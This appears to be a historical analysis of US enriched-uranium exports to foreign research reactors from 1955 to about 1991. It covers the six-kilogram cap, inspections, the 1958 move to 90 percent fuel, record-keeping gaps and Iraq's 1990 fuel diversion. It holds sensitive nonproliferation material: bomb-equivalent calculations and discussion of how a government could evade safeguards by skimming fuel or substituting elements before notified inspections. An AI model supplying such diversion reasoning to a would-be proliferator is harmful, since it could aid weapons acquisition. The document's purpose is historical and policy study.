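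### One refuelling of a 5-megawatt reactor

A low-power reactor needed well under six kilograms of U-235. The exception for fuel that was cooling or in transit was for reactors such as Brazil's IAE-R1, which Brown and Glaser list as a 5-megawatt reactor that first ran in 1957, and Denmark's DR-2, which had the same power and first ran in 1958. The usual core of such a reactor held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium, containing 4 to 6 kilograms of U-235, so the first core alone could fill the cap.

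A reactor in the middle of that range might have 5 kilograms of U-235 in 25 kilograms of uranium. Hafstad's figures for both the Materials Testing Reactor and the Oak Ridge pool reactor on 20 percent fuel work out at about 167 megawatt-days per kilogram of U-235 (one megawatt-day is one megawatt of heat for one day). At that rate, a 5-kilogram core running continuously at 5 megawatts would last about 167 days, or five and a half months.

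A reactor uses up about 1.25 grams of U-235 per megawatt-day, so in that time the core would lose only about one kilogram. It would need replacing with four kilograms still in it, because it would have too little U-235, and too many neutron-absorbing waste products, to sustain the chain reaction at full power. The old fuel would be intensely radioactive, so the operator would have to keep it under water for months before shipping it. The table is based on four months of cooling and a replacement core that arrives just before the first one is spent.

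| Stage | U-235 in the reactor | U-235 elsewhere in the country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First core loaded | 5.0 kg | none | 5.0 kg |
| Day 167: replacement core arrives | 4.0 kg | 5.0 kg, fresh | 9.0 kg |
| Operator swaps the cores | 5.0 kg | 4.0 kg, cooling | 9.0 kg |
| Four months later: old core ready to ship | 4.2 kg | 4.0 kg, cooled | 8.2 kg |
| Old core leaves the country | 4.2 kg | none | 4.2 kg |

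Under a strict six-kilogram limit, the AEC could have delivered only two kilograms of fresh U-235 while the old core was still in the country. The reactor would have run for five and a half months and then stood idle for at least four. Replacing a few fuel elements at a time, as operators often do, would have smoothed out the peak but not removed the backlog of cooling fuel. Without the exception, a 5-megawatt reactor would have been nearly useless for long experiments or a steady supply of isotopes.

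With both a fresh core and a used one, the country had more than enough material for a bomb, which the cap was supposed to prevent. The fresh core in this example is about 80 percent of what a one-kiloton bomb requires by Hafstad's formula. The used core, now enriched to about 16.5 percent, is a little over half of what a bomb would require at that enrichment. Together they come to about 1.4 bombs. If cooling and shipping took longer than five and a half months, the next replacement would arrive while two used cores were still in the country, and the total would reach 13 kilograms. When US officials added up their commitments in early 1957, they counted these allowances as tripling the amounts stated in the agreements. For a standard research agreement, this would mean 18 kilograms of U-235, or roughly three bombs.

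These totals overstate the danger somewhat, because used fuel is harder to divert than fresh fuel. A chemist can handle fresh fuel plates at an ordinary bench. To recover uranium from used ones, a country needs a plant with thick shielding and remote handling, which few countries had in the 1950s. In the table, the fresh fuel never exceeds five kilograms. The AEC could have preserved most of the cap's value by limiting fresh fuel to six kilograms and treating the cooling fuel separately, but the agreement did not make that distinction. It left the amount and kind of extra fuel to the AEC's judgement.

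### How a quantity cap works as a safeguard

A quantity cap limits what a government would gain from diversion, the secret transfer of material from a civilian programme to a military one, whereas most safeguards are meant to detect diversion or theft. A government that took all six kilograms at 20 percent would have at most one weapon of about one kiloton, and a government with inexperienced designers would probably have none.

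The cap also made diversion hard to hide. Because the limit was so close to the amount needed for one bomb, a government would have to empty its reactor to get enough material. The reactor would then stop, its staff and users would notice, and its next annual report would show months without power. An inspector could rule this out by looking into the pool to see whether the reactor was running. If a country held enough material for ten bombs, he would have to account for it to within a tenth to be sure that one bomb's worth was not missing.

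A government might instead try to take a little from each load. If it kept back 5 percent of every 5-kilogram core, it would need about 25 refuellings, or more than eleven years, to collect enough for a bomb. Under the return clause, the used fuel would go back to the AEC, whose chemists could measure the remaining U-235 when they dissolved the elements. They could then compare it with the amount that should have remained according to the reactor's power records. In the example above, a core that started with five kilograms and ran for 833 megawatt-days should come back with about four. If it came back with three and a half, the government would have to explain the difference. Falsifying the power log would not help much, because the waste products in the fuel would show how long the reactor had run and at what power.

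This check is slow because the results arrive only after the fuel has cooled, been shipped overseas and been processed at a chemical plant. Without a cap, a supplier that relied on this check might discover a loss only after the recipient had built several weapons. The cap made the delay tolerable by keeping any loss in that time small.

The third protection was that the AEC could refuse to supply more fuel. A 5-megawatt reactor would need a new core about twice a year. The threat of refusal could deter a government from stealing a second bomb's worth of fuel, but not the first, which it would already have. The strength of the threat also depended on how much the government valued its reactor. A one-megawatt pool reactor would need a new load only every 500 days, so the AEC would have leverage less often, though less fuel would be at risk.

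Each of these protections made up for a weakness in another. The cap kept the loss small, a large theft would be visible because it meant emptying the reactor, and the returned fuel would expose small thefts. The AEC could also withhold refills, a penalty the treaty text lacked. The system was stronger than the loose wording about observers suggests, but it weakened as soon as the AEC used its discretion to allow more fuel. At nine kilograms, a country could set aside a fresh five-kilogram core and keep its reactor running on the old one for a few more days or weeks. At 18 kilograms, it could take a full bomb's worth without stopping the reactor.

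### Inspections, on paper and in practice

The State Department and Atomic Energy Commission's *Joint Progress Report (State Department and AEC) on Implementation of NSC 5507/2* (1957), a review of the government's policy on peaceful uses of atomic energy, acknowledged that the United States had not carried out a single inspection under its agreements by late February 1957. There was little to inspect, because it had not yet sent a sizeable quantity of enriched uranium to any one country. The two agencies also admitted that they had not yet solved the practical problems of applying the safeguards.

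By 1965 the AEC had an inspection routine, which its staff described to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Inspections followed a six-monthly schedule, though how often each site was inspected depended on the reactor, the material, and whether the country had a plant that could extract uranium and plutonium from used fuel. The American embassy usually told the host government about three weeks in advance. Before leaving, the inspectors compared the country's reports with the AEC's own records of what it had shipped. On site, they counted the fresh fuel elements, checked serial numbers where the shipping papers listed them, and held a gamma-ray detector to some of the elements to confirm that they contained enriched uranium.

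To check used fuel, the inspectors counted the elements in the storage pool and looked for Cerenkov radiation, the blue glow that very radioactive fuel produces in water and a dummy element would not. They usually could not measure the uranium inside a running reactor, so they relied on indirect evidence, such as the temperature and flow of the cooling water, from which they could calculate the reactor's power. In a pool reactor they could also count the elements in the core from above.

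This routine was good at finding missing fuel elements but much less good at finding a few missing grams, which was the right priority for a country with about one bomb's worth of fuel. The three weeks' notice was a greater weakness, because a government might have time to put borrowed or substitute elements in the empty places. However, the replacements would have had to be convincing, and the AEC would still analyse the real elements when they came back.

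The AEC decided how often to visit each site using the criteria of the IAEA, which was by then taking over many of these inspections. According to the same hearings, the IAEA had set the frequency for small reactors to detect the diversion of 200 grams of fissionable material between visits, with up to six visits a year for a reactor of 100 megawatts. This method did not require a cap, but without one it relied more on inspectors. In 1965 Israel's limit stood at 10 kilograms of U-235, mainly for a 5-megawatt pool reactor at Nahal Soreq. The AEC had raised some countries' limits much earlier, doubling those of Denmark, West Germany and Sweden to 12 kilograms in February and March 1957.

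### Other suppliers and pooling between countries

The cap applied only to uranium supplied by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A country could hold six kilograms from the United States and another six from someone else without breaking its agreement. In the mid-1950s this was mainly a future risk, because hardly any other country could make enriched uranium. The State Department and the AEC noted that, outside the communist bloc, the Soviet Union had offered nothing beyond isotopes and training, except to Yugoslavia and Egypt.

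The United States was already trying to get other exporters to adopt similar terms. By early 1957 Britain had written comparable safeguards into draft agreements with West Germany and Japan, and Canada had told prospective uranium buyers that it planned to require them. The Soviet Union gave an evasive answer when asked. These efforts concerned inspection and promises of peaceful use. The two agencies reported no attempt to agree on a combined limit for each country, which the cap would have needed once there was a second supplier. In 1965 AEC staff warned of a related danger, that suppliers might compete for customers by offering weaker safeguards.

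Countries could get around the cap by pooling their fuel, even if they had only one supplier. Two countries with full allowances would together hold 60 kilograms of 20 percent uranium. By Hafstad's formula, they could build two one-kiloton bombs, or put all of it into one, which would give a less expert design a better chance of working. The 29 research agreements of mid-1957 would have allowed at least 174 kilograms of U-235 in total. Article VII of Israel's agreement forbade it to transfer fuel without the AEC's consent, so pooling would have required at least one government to violate its agreement, and probably two to keep the transfer secret. This legal restriction made pooling unlikely, but the cap did nothing more to prevent it. American policy also encouraged neighbouring countries to share nuclear facilities, particularly in Europe and Asia, which made it less natural to set limits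 country by country.

### Plutonium and reactors that needed no enriched fuel

A country could also make its own bomb material, though this was a small risk with the research reactors that the programme supplied. At the rate in Hafstad's table for 20 percent fuel, a 5-megawatt reactor would make about 36 grams of plutonium a year, which would leave the country inside the used fuel. The guarantee in Article VII covered American equipment as well as fuel, so using the reactor to make plutonium for weapons from other uranium would also have been a breach. However, no limit applied to the amount of plutonium a country could make. In 1957 the State Department and Atomic Energy Commission observed that government policy addressed only the material supplied to other countries, and that controlling the material made in those countries' reactors now appeared to be at least as important.

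Reactors that used no American fuel were a larger problem. A natural-uranium reactor costs more than a pool reactor of the same neutron flux, but it produces plutonium readily, and its owner does not need an enriched-uranium supplier or have to accept the terms of a supplier's agreement. The two agencies reported that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, did not want to depend on the United States, and that these and other countries seemed to be planning for domestic or "uncontrolled" sources of nuclear material. India appeared determined to avoid safeguards.

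This gave the United States a reason not to make its limits too tight. Seaborg told Congress in 1965 that the risk of a country turning to weapons fell each time it chose an American reactor or American fuel, because safeguards came with them. On that view, a cap that left reactors idle might drive customers to natural uranium and reduce American oversight. The exception for cooling fuel also looks more sensible, since the United States gave up a little control over the material to keep the customer. The argument depends, though, on a country choosing one kind of reactor rather than both.

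Israel chose both. Two years after Israel signed the agreement with Washington, France agreed to supply it with a large reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. The reactor used natural uranium and heavy water, had a stated power of about 24 megawatts, and began operating in the early 1960s. Such reactors make a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so at its stated power this one could produce around six kilograms in a year of 300 running days, more than 150 times as much as the 5-megawatt reactor in the example above. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most outside experts believe that it does and that the plutonium came from Dimona.

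None of the limits in the 1955 agreement applied to Dimona. The fuel contained no enriched uranium, the AEC had not supplied it, and the clauses on records and observers covered only American material and reactors built under the agreement. Israel could comply with the six-kilogram cap at Nahal Soreq while it built a much larger source of bomb material at Dimona. The United States could not have prevented this even by refusing to supply any enriched uranium, since Dimona's reactor did not use it.

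The American programme may have helped Israel a little with skills. Its stated aims included training in nuclear engineering, and by mid-1957 the Atomic Energy Commission had taught 211 students from 41 countries in its special courses. Someone who can run a pool reactor knows much of what is needed to run another kind. But Israel also had capable physicists and extensive French help, so the American contribution was probably not decisive.

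## From a limit per country to a limit per reactor core (1956–1958)

The AEC began to relax the six-kilogram cap in June 1956, before most of the reactors it covered existed. It first allowed some countries more fuel at 20 percent enrichment, then let a few of them have a small amount at 90 percent, which is borderline weapon grade, for one specialised reactor each. In 1958 it offered 90 percent fuel for research reactors generally, as long as no core held more than eight kilograms of U-235.

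### Twelve kilograms, then five hundred

Denmark and Sweden were planning test reactors that needed more fuel than their agreements allowed. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) *Commission Decisions* (1956) show that the commissioners approved additional U-235 for both on 12 June 1956. Two weeks later, according to the minutes of the AEC's *Meeting No. 1210* (1956), they approved an amendment raising Sweden's cap from six to twelve kilograms, still at 20 percent enrichment. Sweden would receive the second six kilograms only after AEC staff confirmed that its reactor needed them.

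By Hafstad's formula, twelve kilograms at 20 percent was enough for about two one-kiloton bombs. Almost two years before it gave up the enrichment ceiling, the AEC had therefore given up the principle that no country should hold more than one bomb's worth. The law still required the president to find that each amendment posed no unreasonable risk to American security, but in the Swedish case the staff judged the amendment by what the reactor needed.

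Countries that wanted nuclear power needed far more enriched uranium. The New Zealand newspaper Press, in *Atom Power* (1956), reported that Australia could buy up to 500 kilograms under a new agreement, and France 40 kilograms. Switzerland and the Netherlands also got 500 kilograms of U-235 for the ten years of their agreements. These amounts were for demonstrating nuclear power, not running a large power industry.

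If Australia had taken all 500 kilograms at 20 percent enrichment, it would have had enough for about 80 bombs by Hafstad's formula, but this overstates the danger because power reactors mostly used much less enriched fuel. In 1956 the AEC expected a reactor planned for the Brussels World's Fair to need 6,000 pounds of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, at 4 to 5 percent enrichment. That amount would contain roughly 75 to 90 kilograms of U-235, more than twelve times the standard cap, in uranium that Hafstad thought could not explode in any quantity. A flat cap on U-235 applied regardless of enrichment, so the AEC could not have kept it for power reactors, whatever it thought about the risk of bombs.

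### Ninety percent fuel for testing reactors

The Australian, Swiss and Dutch agreements also exceeded the enrichment ceiling. Each allowed up to six of the 500 kilograms to be enriched to 90 percent for a materials testing reactor, which exposes fuel and structural metals to intense neutron bombardment. Belgium, which was planning a 25-megawatt testing reactor at Mol, got eight kilograms. The extra two kilograms appeared to AEC staff to be political, a way to show Belgium's preferred position among America's partners.

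The research agreements had also used the figure of six kilograms, which was enough for one bomb at the enrichment they allowed. At 90 percent enrichment, Hafstad's formula gives 2.15 kilograms of U-235 for a one-kiloton bomb, so six kilograms was enough for nearly three. The figure was more likely based on the fuel a testing reactor needed. The Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho ran on 4.6 kilograms at 93 percent, and six would have left some margin for a different design.

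When the commissioners approved Belgium's eight kilograms, an AEC official told them that the Belgian government would accept safeguards and control provisions in its agreement. Two years later, the AEC adopted the same exchange of more sensitive fuel for stronger inspection rights as its general policy.

### The decision of March 1958

James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, circulated the AEC and State Department's progress report for the first half of 1958 with his *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. According to the report, the AEC decided in March to permit exports of uranium enriched to 90 percent for both research and materials testing reactors. No core could hold more than eight kilograms of U-235, and recipients had to accept the comprehensive safeguards that the United States had been writing into its power agreements. The AEC announced the change in April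 and invited countries whose agreements lacked these safeguards to request amendments.

The eight-kilogram limit, which AEC staff had seen as a favour to Belgium in 1956, was now available to any country that accepted the safeguards. The AEC may have adopted the largest exception it had already made, since refusing other allies what Belgium had would have been awkward. The number cannot have come from Hafstad's reasoning, which would have led to about two kilograms.

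### Denmark, Japan and Euratom

The first country to benefit was Denmark, whose 5-megawatt DR-2 reactor was nearly ready. Denmark's cap had already risen to twelve kilograms in 1957. The catalogue entry for *Atomic energy, cooperation for civil uses*, in the Treaties and Other International Acts Series, records that the two governments signed a further amendment on 26 June 1958, which took effect on 8 September. The amendment allowed fuel enriched to 90 percent for a research reactor. Austria asked for the same change that summer. Brazil asked to raise its cap from six to twelve kilograms and got fifteen, but only at 20 percent enrichment. For a time, some countries still had a cap on their total holdings of low-enriched fuel while others were getting highly enriched fuel on the new terms.

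Japan's agreement changed while it was still awaiting ratification. The version signed on 16 June 1958 (The World and Japan Database, *Agreement for Cooperation*, 1958) allowed Japan a net total of 2,700 kilograms of U-235 over ten years, normally at up to 20 percent enrichment. In calculating the net total, Japan could subtract any U-235 it returned or passed on with American approval, but not what its reactors had consumed. Japan had asked for 7,000 kilograms, but the United States had refused to count reactor projects that were not yet firm.

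A separate clause limited how much fuel Japan could hold at any one time. Unlike the six-kilogram model, it allowed enough for "the full loading of each defined reactor project", plus whatever the AEC thought necessary to keep the reactors running while used fuel was cooling, in transit or being chemically processed. The research agreements of 1955 had allowed such extra fuel as an exception to a fixed cap. Japan's agreement based the whole limit on the reactors' needs, so the permitted amount rose with every reactor that Japan decided to build.

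The June version provided 90 percent fuel for only one materials testing reactor, with a load of up to six kilograms. On 9 October, the two governments signed the *Protocol Amending the Agreement for Cooperation* (The World and Japan Database, 1958), which extended the offer to "research and materials testing reactors", each with a load of up to eight kilograms. There was no longer a fixed limit on how many reactors could use this fuel.

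The United States made a similar offer to Euratom, the atomic energy community of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958), signed on 8 November, provided for the sale of a net 30,000 kilograms of U-235, mainly for power reactors. It limited power reactor fuel to 20 percent enrichment but allowed 90 percent for research and testing reactors with loads of up to eight kilograms. Another clause let the AEC supply highly enriched material "for use for research purposes" and set no maximum quantity.

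| Agreement | Limit on total U-235 | Fuel enriched to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard research agreement, 1955 | 6 kg at a time | None |
| Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands, 1956 | 500 kg over ten years | 6 kg for a materials testing reactor |
| Japan, June 1958 | 2,700 kg net over ten years | One materials testing reactor, with a load of up to 6 kg |
| Japan, October 1958 | 2,700 kg net over ten years | Research and testing reactors, each with a load of up to 8 kg |
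| Euratom, November 1958 | 30,000 kg net | Research and testing reactors, each with a load of up to 8 kg, plus material for research |

The United States and Britain similarly agreed to supply the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with uranium enriched up to 20 percent. According to the IAEA, they also agreed that individual supply contracts could set a higher level for research and testing reactors.

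Israel obtained 90 percent enriched fuel in 1959, the year before its pool reactor at Nahal Soreq started up. JTA reported in *U.S. to Give Israel Enriched Uranium for Atom Reactor; Pact Signed* that the higher enrichment was important to the reactor's operation. Israel's agreement still had a national cap, which was ten kilograms in 1965. At 90 percent enrichment, that was enough for more than four bombs by Hafstad's formula, so the cap no longer served its intended purpose.

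### How many bombs one core could make

At 90 percent enrichment, a core with the full eight kilograms of U-235 contained enough for 3.7 one-kiloton bombs by Hafstad's formula. The change also mattered for reactors that needed less than eight kilograms, as most research reactors did. A 5-megawatt reactor with five kilograms of U-235 in 20 percent fuel had about 80 percent of what one bomb required. With 90 percent fuel, the same reactor would need only about four kilograms, but that would be enough for almost two bombs.

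Refuelling increased the total a country held. If a reactor has used up a fifth of its eight-kilogram core when a fresh one arrives, the country then holds 14.4 kilograms, or between six and seven bombs' worth. It could divert the fresh core, enough for more than three bombs, without shutting down its reactor.

Small thefts would also add up faster. A government that held back 5 percent of each eight-kilogram core of 90 percent fuel would have enough for a bomb after six refuellings, instead of about 25 with five-kilogram cores of 20 percent fuel.

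The limit on each core also did not stop a country from building more reactors. Three reactors with full eight-kilogram cores would contain enough U-235 for eleven bombs, even with no spare fuel in the country. The AEC could still refuse to supply 90 percent fuel, which the Japanese and Euratom agreements let it provide "upon request and in its discretion". That discretion was now the main restraint on how much highly enriched fuel a country could accumulate.

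These figures are for a very skilled designer. A country would need more than three full cores to reach the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. But the United States had used Hafstad's stricter figures to decide what was safe to export, and it had no new evidence that bombs needed more uranium than he thought.

### Inspection in place of scarcity

The United States obtained much stronger rights in return for allowing larger amounts of fuel and higher enrichment. Its 1955 agreement with Israel had provided for occasional observation and annual reports. The stronger rights appear in the text of the June 1958 agreement in the World and Japan Database.

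The United States could review the design of reactors and other important equipment before Japan used American material in them. It could require operating records and send inspectors wherever they needed to go to account for the material. The inspectors could take their own measurements, and Japanese officials could accompany them. The AEC could require Japan to put any nuclear material it was not using in an approved store. If Japan broke the terms and did not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the United States could end the agreement and demand everything back.

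The safeguards also covered plutonium made in American reactors or from American fuel, which the six-kilogram cap had not. In this respect, the new terms controlled a country more tightly than the old terms did, even with their small allowance. But inspectors might discover that fuel was missing only after a government had taken it, and the right to demand its return would be of little use once it was in a weapon. When a country held enough fuel for several bombs instead of one, the United States had to rely much more on inspectors arriving in time and on the government keeping its promise.

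The AEC treated caps and inspections as alternatives in its rule on ordinary uranium. In May 1958 it allowed American producers to sell uranium ores and concentrates abroad. According to the report that Lay circulated, a country could buy a total of 1,000 kilograms without adequate safeguards but needed them to buy more. A thousand kilograms was useful for research but too little to run a natural-uranium reactor, which needs several tonnes.

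By mid-1958 AEC teams had inspected the start-up and early operation of six American-built reactors abroad without difficulty. But the two agencies told the Council that finding and training enough inspectors for a worldwide system remained "a formidable problem", and that inspection could become a serious political problem. They were waiting for a study of tamper-proof instruments that might reduce the number of inspectors needed.

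Euratom, rather than the United States, would run the inspections, following agreed principles, and its inspectors would have access at all times to the relevant places, records and people. The United States would help set up the system and could end the programme if Euratom did not maintain it. The two sides would also exchange visits, and each could check the other's system by scientific methods that both had approved.

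Sterling Cole, the head of the IAEA, thought his agency should do the inspecting. The AEC and the State Department considered that politically infeasible, though they expected other countries to complain about Euratom's special treatment. They defended this treatment by citing the members' NATO ties to the United States and American support for European unity. For Euratom's six members, the protection rested largely on trust between allies. The promises covered American material and anything made with it, so they did not prevent France from continuing the separate weapons programme that led to its first nuclear test in 1960.

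### Why the AEC changed the rule

The AEC and the State Department gave the Council two reasons for the March decision. Higher enrichment would make foreign reactors "more efficient and economical", and American manufacturers had experienced "considerable difficulty in fabricating sound 20 per cent elements". The second reason concerned the part of Hafstad's plan he had tested least, the dense fuel made from pressed powders. At 90 percent enrichment, manufacturers needed less than a quarter as much uranium and could return to the dilute alloys they already knew how to make.

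The efficiency argument is sound but weaker for small reactors. The loss of neutron flux that Hafstad had calculated for the Materials Testing Reactor mattered to engineers testing materials, but a university training students could easily have accepted it. The *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2017) attributes the switch to designers who wanted more powerful reactors and found that the low-enriched fuel of the 1950s had "soon reached its limits". This explanation fits Belgium's 25-megawatt reactor better than Denmark's 5-megawatt one. If performance had been the only concern, the AEC could have kept the exception for testing reactors and the ceiling for all others.

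Commercial interests probably contributed, though the two agencies did not list them among their reasons. American companies had built, were building or had contracts for 25 research reactors in 16 countries. Poor fuel would have hurt their reputation just as governments were choosing suppliers for much larger power reactors. Brown and Glaser link American reactor sales to the strain on the quantity limit, not to the rise in enrichment. American firms already dominated the foreign market while selling reactors for 20 percent fuel, so there is little sign that they were losing orders because of the ceiling. The US government also had money at stake. Since 1955 it had offered to pay half the cost of a foreign research reactor, up to $350,000, and by September 1958 it had committed to 16 such grants.

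There is less evidence for Soviet competition as a direct cause. The progress report discusses the Soviet Union mainly to note that its nuclear power programme was falling behind schedule, and does not connect the March decision to any Soviet offer of fuel. Competition from Britain's natural-uranium reactors is a somewhat better explanation, at least for the generous power agreements. Lay's enclosure credits American policies on supply and price with making enriched-fuel designs more attractive. But that argument applied to power reactors and did not require exporting uranium enriched to 90 percent.

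Requests from friendly governments led the AEC to keep making exceptions. Sweden asked for more fuel, the AEC approved more for Denmark as well, and Belgium apparently received two extra kilograms because of its political standing. After the announcement, Austria and others sought the new terms. But the manufacturing problem better explains why the AEC turned the exceptions into a general rule in March 1958.

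A much larger supply of enriched uranium made it easy to agree. One country's six kilograms had been a noticeable share of Hafstad's initial 100 kilograms. By early 1957 Eisenhower had made 20,000 kilograms available for other countries, and he later added 29,800. The AEC no longer had to ration fuel for research reactors. An eight-kilogram core was now a trivial share of the supply, although it was still a significant amount for a country that wanted a bomb.

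## Exports of highly enriched fuel and what followed (1958–1991)

After the AEC dropped the 20 percent ceiling in 1958, American exports of highly enriched uranium (HEU) grew from almost nothing to nearly 2.7 tonnes in 1967 and totalled almost 18 tonnes by 1978, according to Brown and Glaser. Hafstad had proposed 100 kilograms of U-235 for the whole programme. At 93 percent, the usual enrichment, the 1967 shipments would have contained about 25 times that amount, or roughly 100 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Most of the fuel went to American allies, and no country is publicly known to have made a weapon from it. But American records of the fuel were incomplete, and inspectors visited some of the reactors less than once a year. In 1990 Iraq set out to make a bomb from similar fuel supplied by France and the Soviet Union.

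### Where the fuel went

In January 2014 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported to Congress on the exports. Its staff compiled the report from nearly 1,700 export transactions and 1,400 import transactions, according to Horn and Emche's *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium* (2015). Exports peaked in the late 1960s, and about 95 percent of them took place before 1990. Horn and Emche attribute the later decline to the closure of many foreign reactors that used the fuel.

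By the end of 2012, the United States had exported about 22,600 kilograms of HEU to 35 countries, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US NRC releases report on the use of HEU in research reactors*. The HEU was for fuel and for targets, which are pieces of uranium that operators irradiate to make medical isotopes.

| What had happened to the uranium by the end of 2012 | Amount | Share of exports |
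|---|---|---|
| Returned to the United States, mostly as used fuel | 7,700 kg | 34 percent |
| Still abroad, in 20 countries | 6,100 kg | 27 percent |
| Diluted to low enrichment | 4,300 kg | 19 percent |
| Burned up in reactors | 2,400 kg | 11 percent |
| In very dilute processing waste | 500 kg | 2 percent |
| Not reconciled in the records | 1,600 kg | 7 percent |

Five countries had 95 percent of the uranium still abroad. The other fifteen had about 300 kilograms between them, an average of 20 kilograms each. That average is less than the IAEA's significant quantity but almost nine times what Hafstad's formula would have allowed a country to hold at 93 percent enrichment.

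NRC staff could not make the records agree for the 1,600 kilograms in the last row. This can happen when a shipment changes form or crosses several borders, so the material is not necessarily missing. But at 93 percent enrichment it would equal about 60 significant quantities, and the records alone cannot show that all of it stayed in civilian use.

### Why reactors switched from 20 percent fuel

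HEU soon became the standard fuel for American-supplied research reactors. According to Brown and Glaser, it went into new reactors and into most of those that had started on 20 percent fuel.

Switching to highly enriched fuel required little rebuilding. *Foreign Research Reactor Irradiated Nuclear Fuel Inventories Containing HEU and LEU* (Matos, 1994) describes the most common kind of fuel as a box-shaped assembly of 10 to 24 plates. A highly enriched assembly with the same outside dimensions could replace an old one, so an operator could change over during ordinary refuelling.

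About four kilograms of U-235 at 93 percent enrichment could replace five at 20 percent, so an operator who loaded five kilograms at 93 percent into the same core had about one kilogram extra. The 5-megawatt reactor in the earlier example consumed only about one kilogram over the life of a core, so the new core might last nearly twice as long. This estimate is rough, since a longer run also builds up more neutron-absorbing waste. The richer fuel appealed even to operators who did not need more neutrons, because they could buy fewer assemblies and shut down less often.

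Other operators wanted more power. In *Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gave this as the main reason for the switch to highly enriched fuel. Getting more power from a core of the same size takes more U-235 in each plate. Fuel makers had little reason to develop denser fuel at 20 percent enrichment as long as the government would export 90 percent enriched uranium.

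Many reactors could have run on fuel enriched to 20 percent. Some operators later said they had not considered the alternatives because they knew too little about them. Choosing highly enriched fuel had no downside for the operators, but it greatly changed what a government could do with the fuel.

### Keeping track without a country cap

An official could check whether a country was within the six-kilogram cap by subtracting the fuel it had returned from what the AEC had shipped, then comparing the result with six kilograms plus whatever the AEC had allowed for cooling fuel. Under the 1958 rules, the right amount depended on how many reactors the country had, how much fuel each one needed, how fast it burned the fuel and how much used fuel was waiting to leave. A country with 40 kilograms might have a good reason for all of it, so the total alone would not indicate a problem.

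GAO found that most of the agreements in force in 1978 still capped how much enriched uranium the United States could supply. But caps such as Japan's 2,700 kilograms were large enough to fuel power reactors for years, so a country could accumulate many bombs' worth of research fuel without coming near them.

GAO published its report on 2 August 1982, after Senator Gary Hart asked how well the United States could account for the exports. The Department of Energy, which by then had the AEC's responsibility for enriched uranium, tracked the material in a central computer system. GAO judged the system "incomplete and inaccurate". The officials who were supposed to use it considered it unreliable and inflexible, and the department had not checked its figures against other records it already had. The department and the NRC also ran three other systems that collected information on the same exports.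 GAO recommended combining them, and the department began a review.

The official export totals differ by well over a tonne. GAO counted more than 16,000 kilograms in 43 countries since 1954. The NRC counted only 35 recipient countries, but the figures Brown and Glaser later took from its study show almost 18,000 kilograms by 1978, four years before GAO reported. The two agencies may have defined the exports differently, so the gap does not measure lost uranium. GAO also warned that the department had not finished verifying the data it used.

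By 1982 only about 7 percent of the exported HEU, a little over a tonne, had come back as used fuel. The 1955 agreements had required countries to return used fuel, but from 1964 the United States reportedly sold some HEU without this condition. US officials also told GAO that the minimum charge for accepting the fuel and the high cost of shipping it were probably deterring some countries. The low return rate weakened the chemical check described earlier and left used fuel to accumulate abroad.

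The Department of Energy replaced its tracking system, but in 1994 GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found that the new one still lacked the information to follow all exported nuclear material. One reason, which better software could not fix, was that the agreements for cooperation did not require other countries to report everything the system needed. A cap on holdings would have required the United States to know each country's current total, giving it a reason to insist on the reports.

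### Inspection intervals and conversion times

GAO cites IAEA estimates that a country could convert diverted HEU into a form usable in a bomb in 7 to 10 days if the HEU is pure and unirradiated. Irradiated HEU, which needs chemical processing behind heavy shielding, would take an estimated one to three months.

GAO learned that the IAEA was carrying out only half of its planned routine inspections. The agency was visiting a number of HEU-fuelled research reactors less than once a year, including a few with significant quantities of fuel. Officials blamed a shortage of inspectors and suitable equipment. Because the IAEA did not publish its results for individual countries, GAO could not tell which reactors were not being visited.

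Theft was also a danger, and a promise from the host government could not remove it. Carter administration officials worried about terrorists, especially at the European plants that made HEU into fuel elements. American teams visited recipient countries to review the guards and locks, but some governments resisted. A few showed the visitors a "representative" site instead of the one with American material, and up to five years could pass between visits. GAO reports that US officials nevertheless thought the reviews had improved security.

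### Iraq's fuel

Iraq had no American HEU. France had supplied two research reactors, the small Tammuz-2 and the larger Tammuz-1, or Osirak, which Israel bombed in June 1981 before it could start up. The Soviet Union had supplied the 5-megawatt IRT-5000. The two surviving reactors were at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection, so the agency inspected the reactors and their fuel.

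Iraq was also running a secret weapons programme. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) reports that Iraq had spent more than $1 billion on uranium enrichment but had made virtually no HEU by the time it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Albright, who took part in the post-war inspections, writes that the leadership ordered the diversion of the reactor fuel in the middle of that month. General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programme, wanted a bomb within six months.

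The full text of the report on exportcontrols.info lists the fuel that Iraq later said it had planned to use. The U-235 figures below are calculated from the amounts and enrichments in that list.

| Fuel | Enrichment | Elements | Uranium before use | U-235 before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tammuz-2, fresh | 93 percent | 1 | 0.4 kg | 0.4 kg |
| Tammuz-2, lightly irradiated | 93 percent | 38 | 11.9 kg | 11.0 kg |
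| IRT-5000, fresh | 80 percent | 68 | 13.7 kg | 11.0 kg |
| IRT-5000, highly irradiated | 80 percent | 68 | 13.5 kg | 10.8 kg |
| All HEU | 84 percent on average | 175 | 39.5 kg | 33.2 kg |

Iraq's fresh Soviet fuel was probably enriched to 80 percent, not the 50 percent given in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The IAEA's *The Implementation of Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1993) records 11.3 kilograms of U-235 in all the fresh HEU that left Iraq after the war. That matches fuel at 80 percent; at 50 percent there would have been only about seven kilograms.

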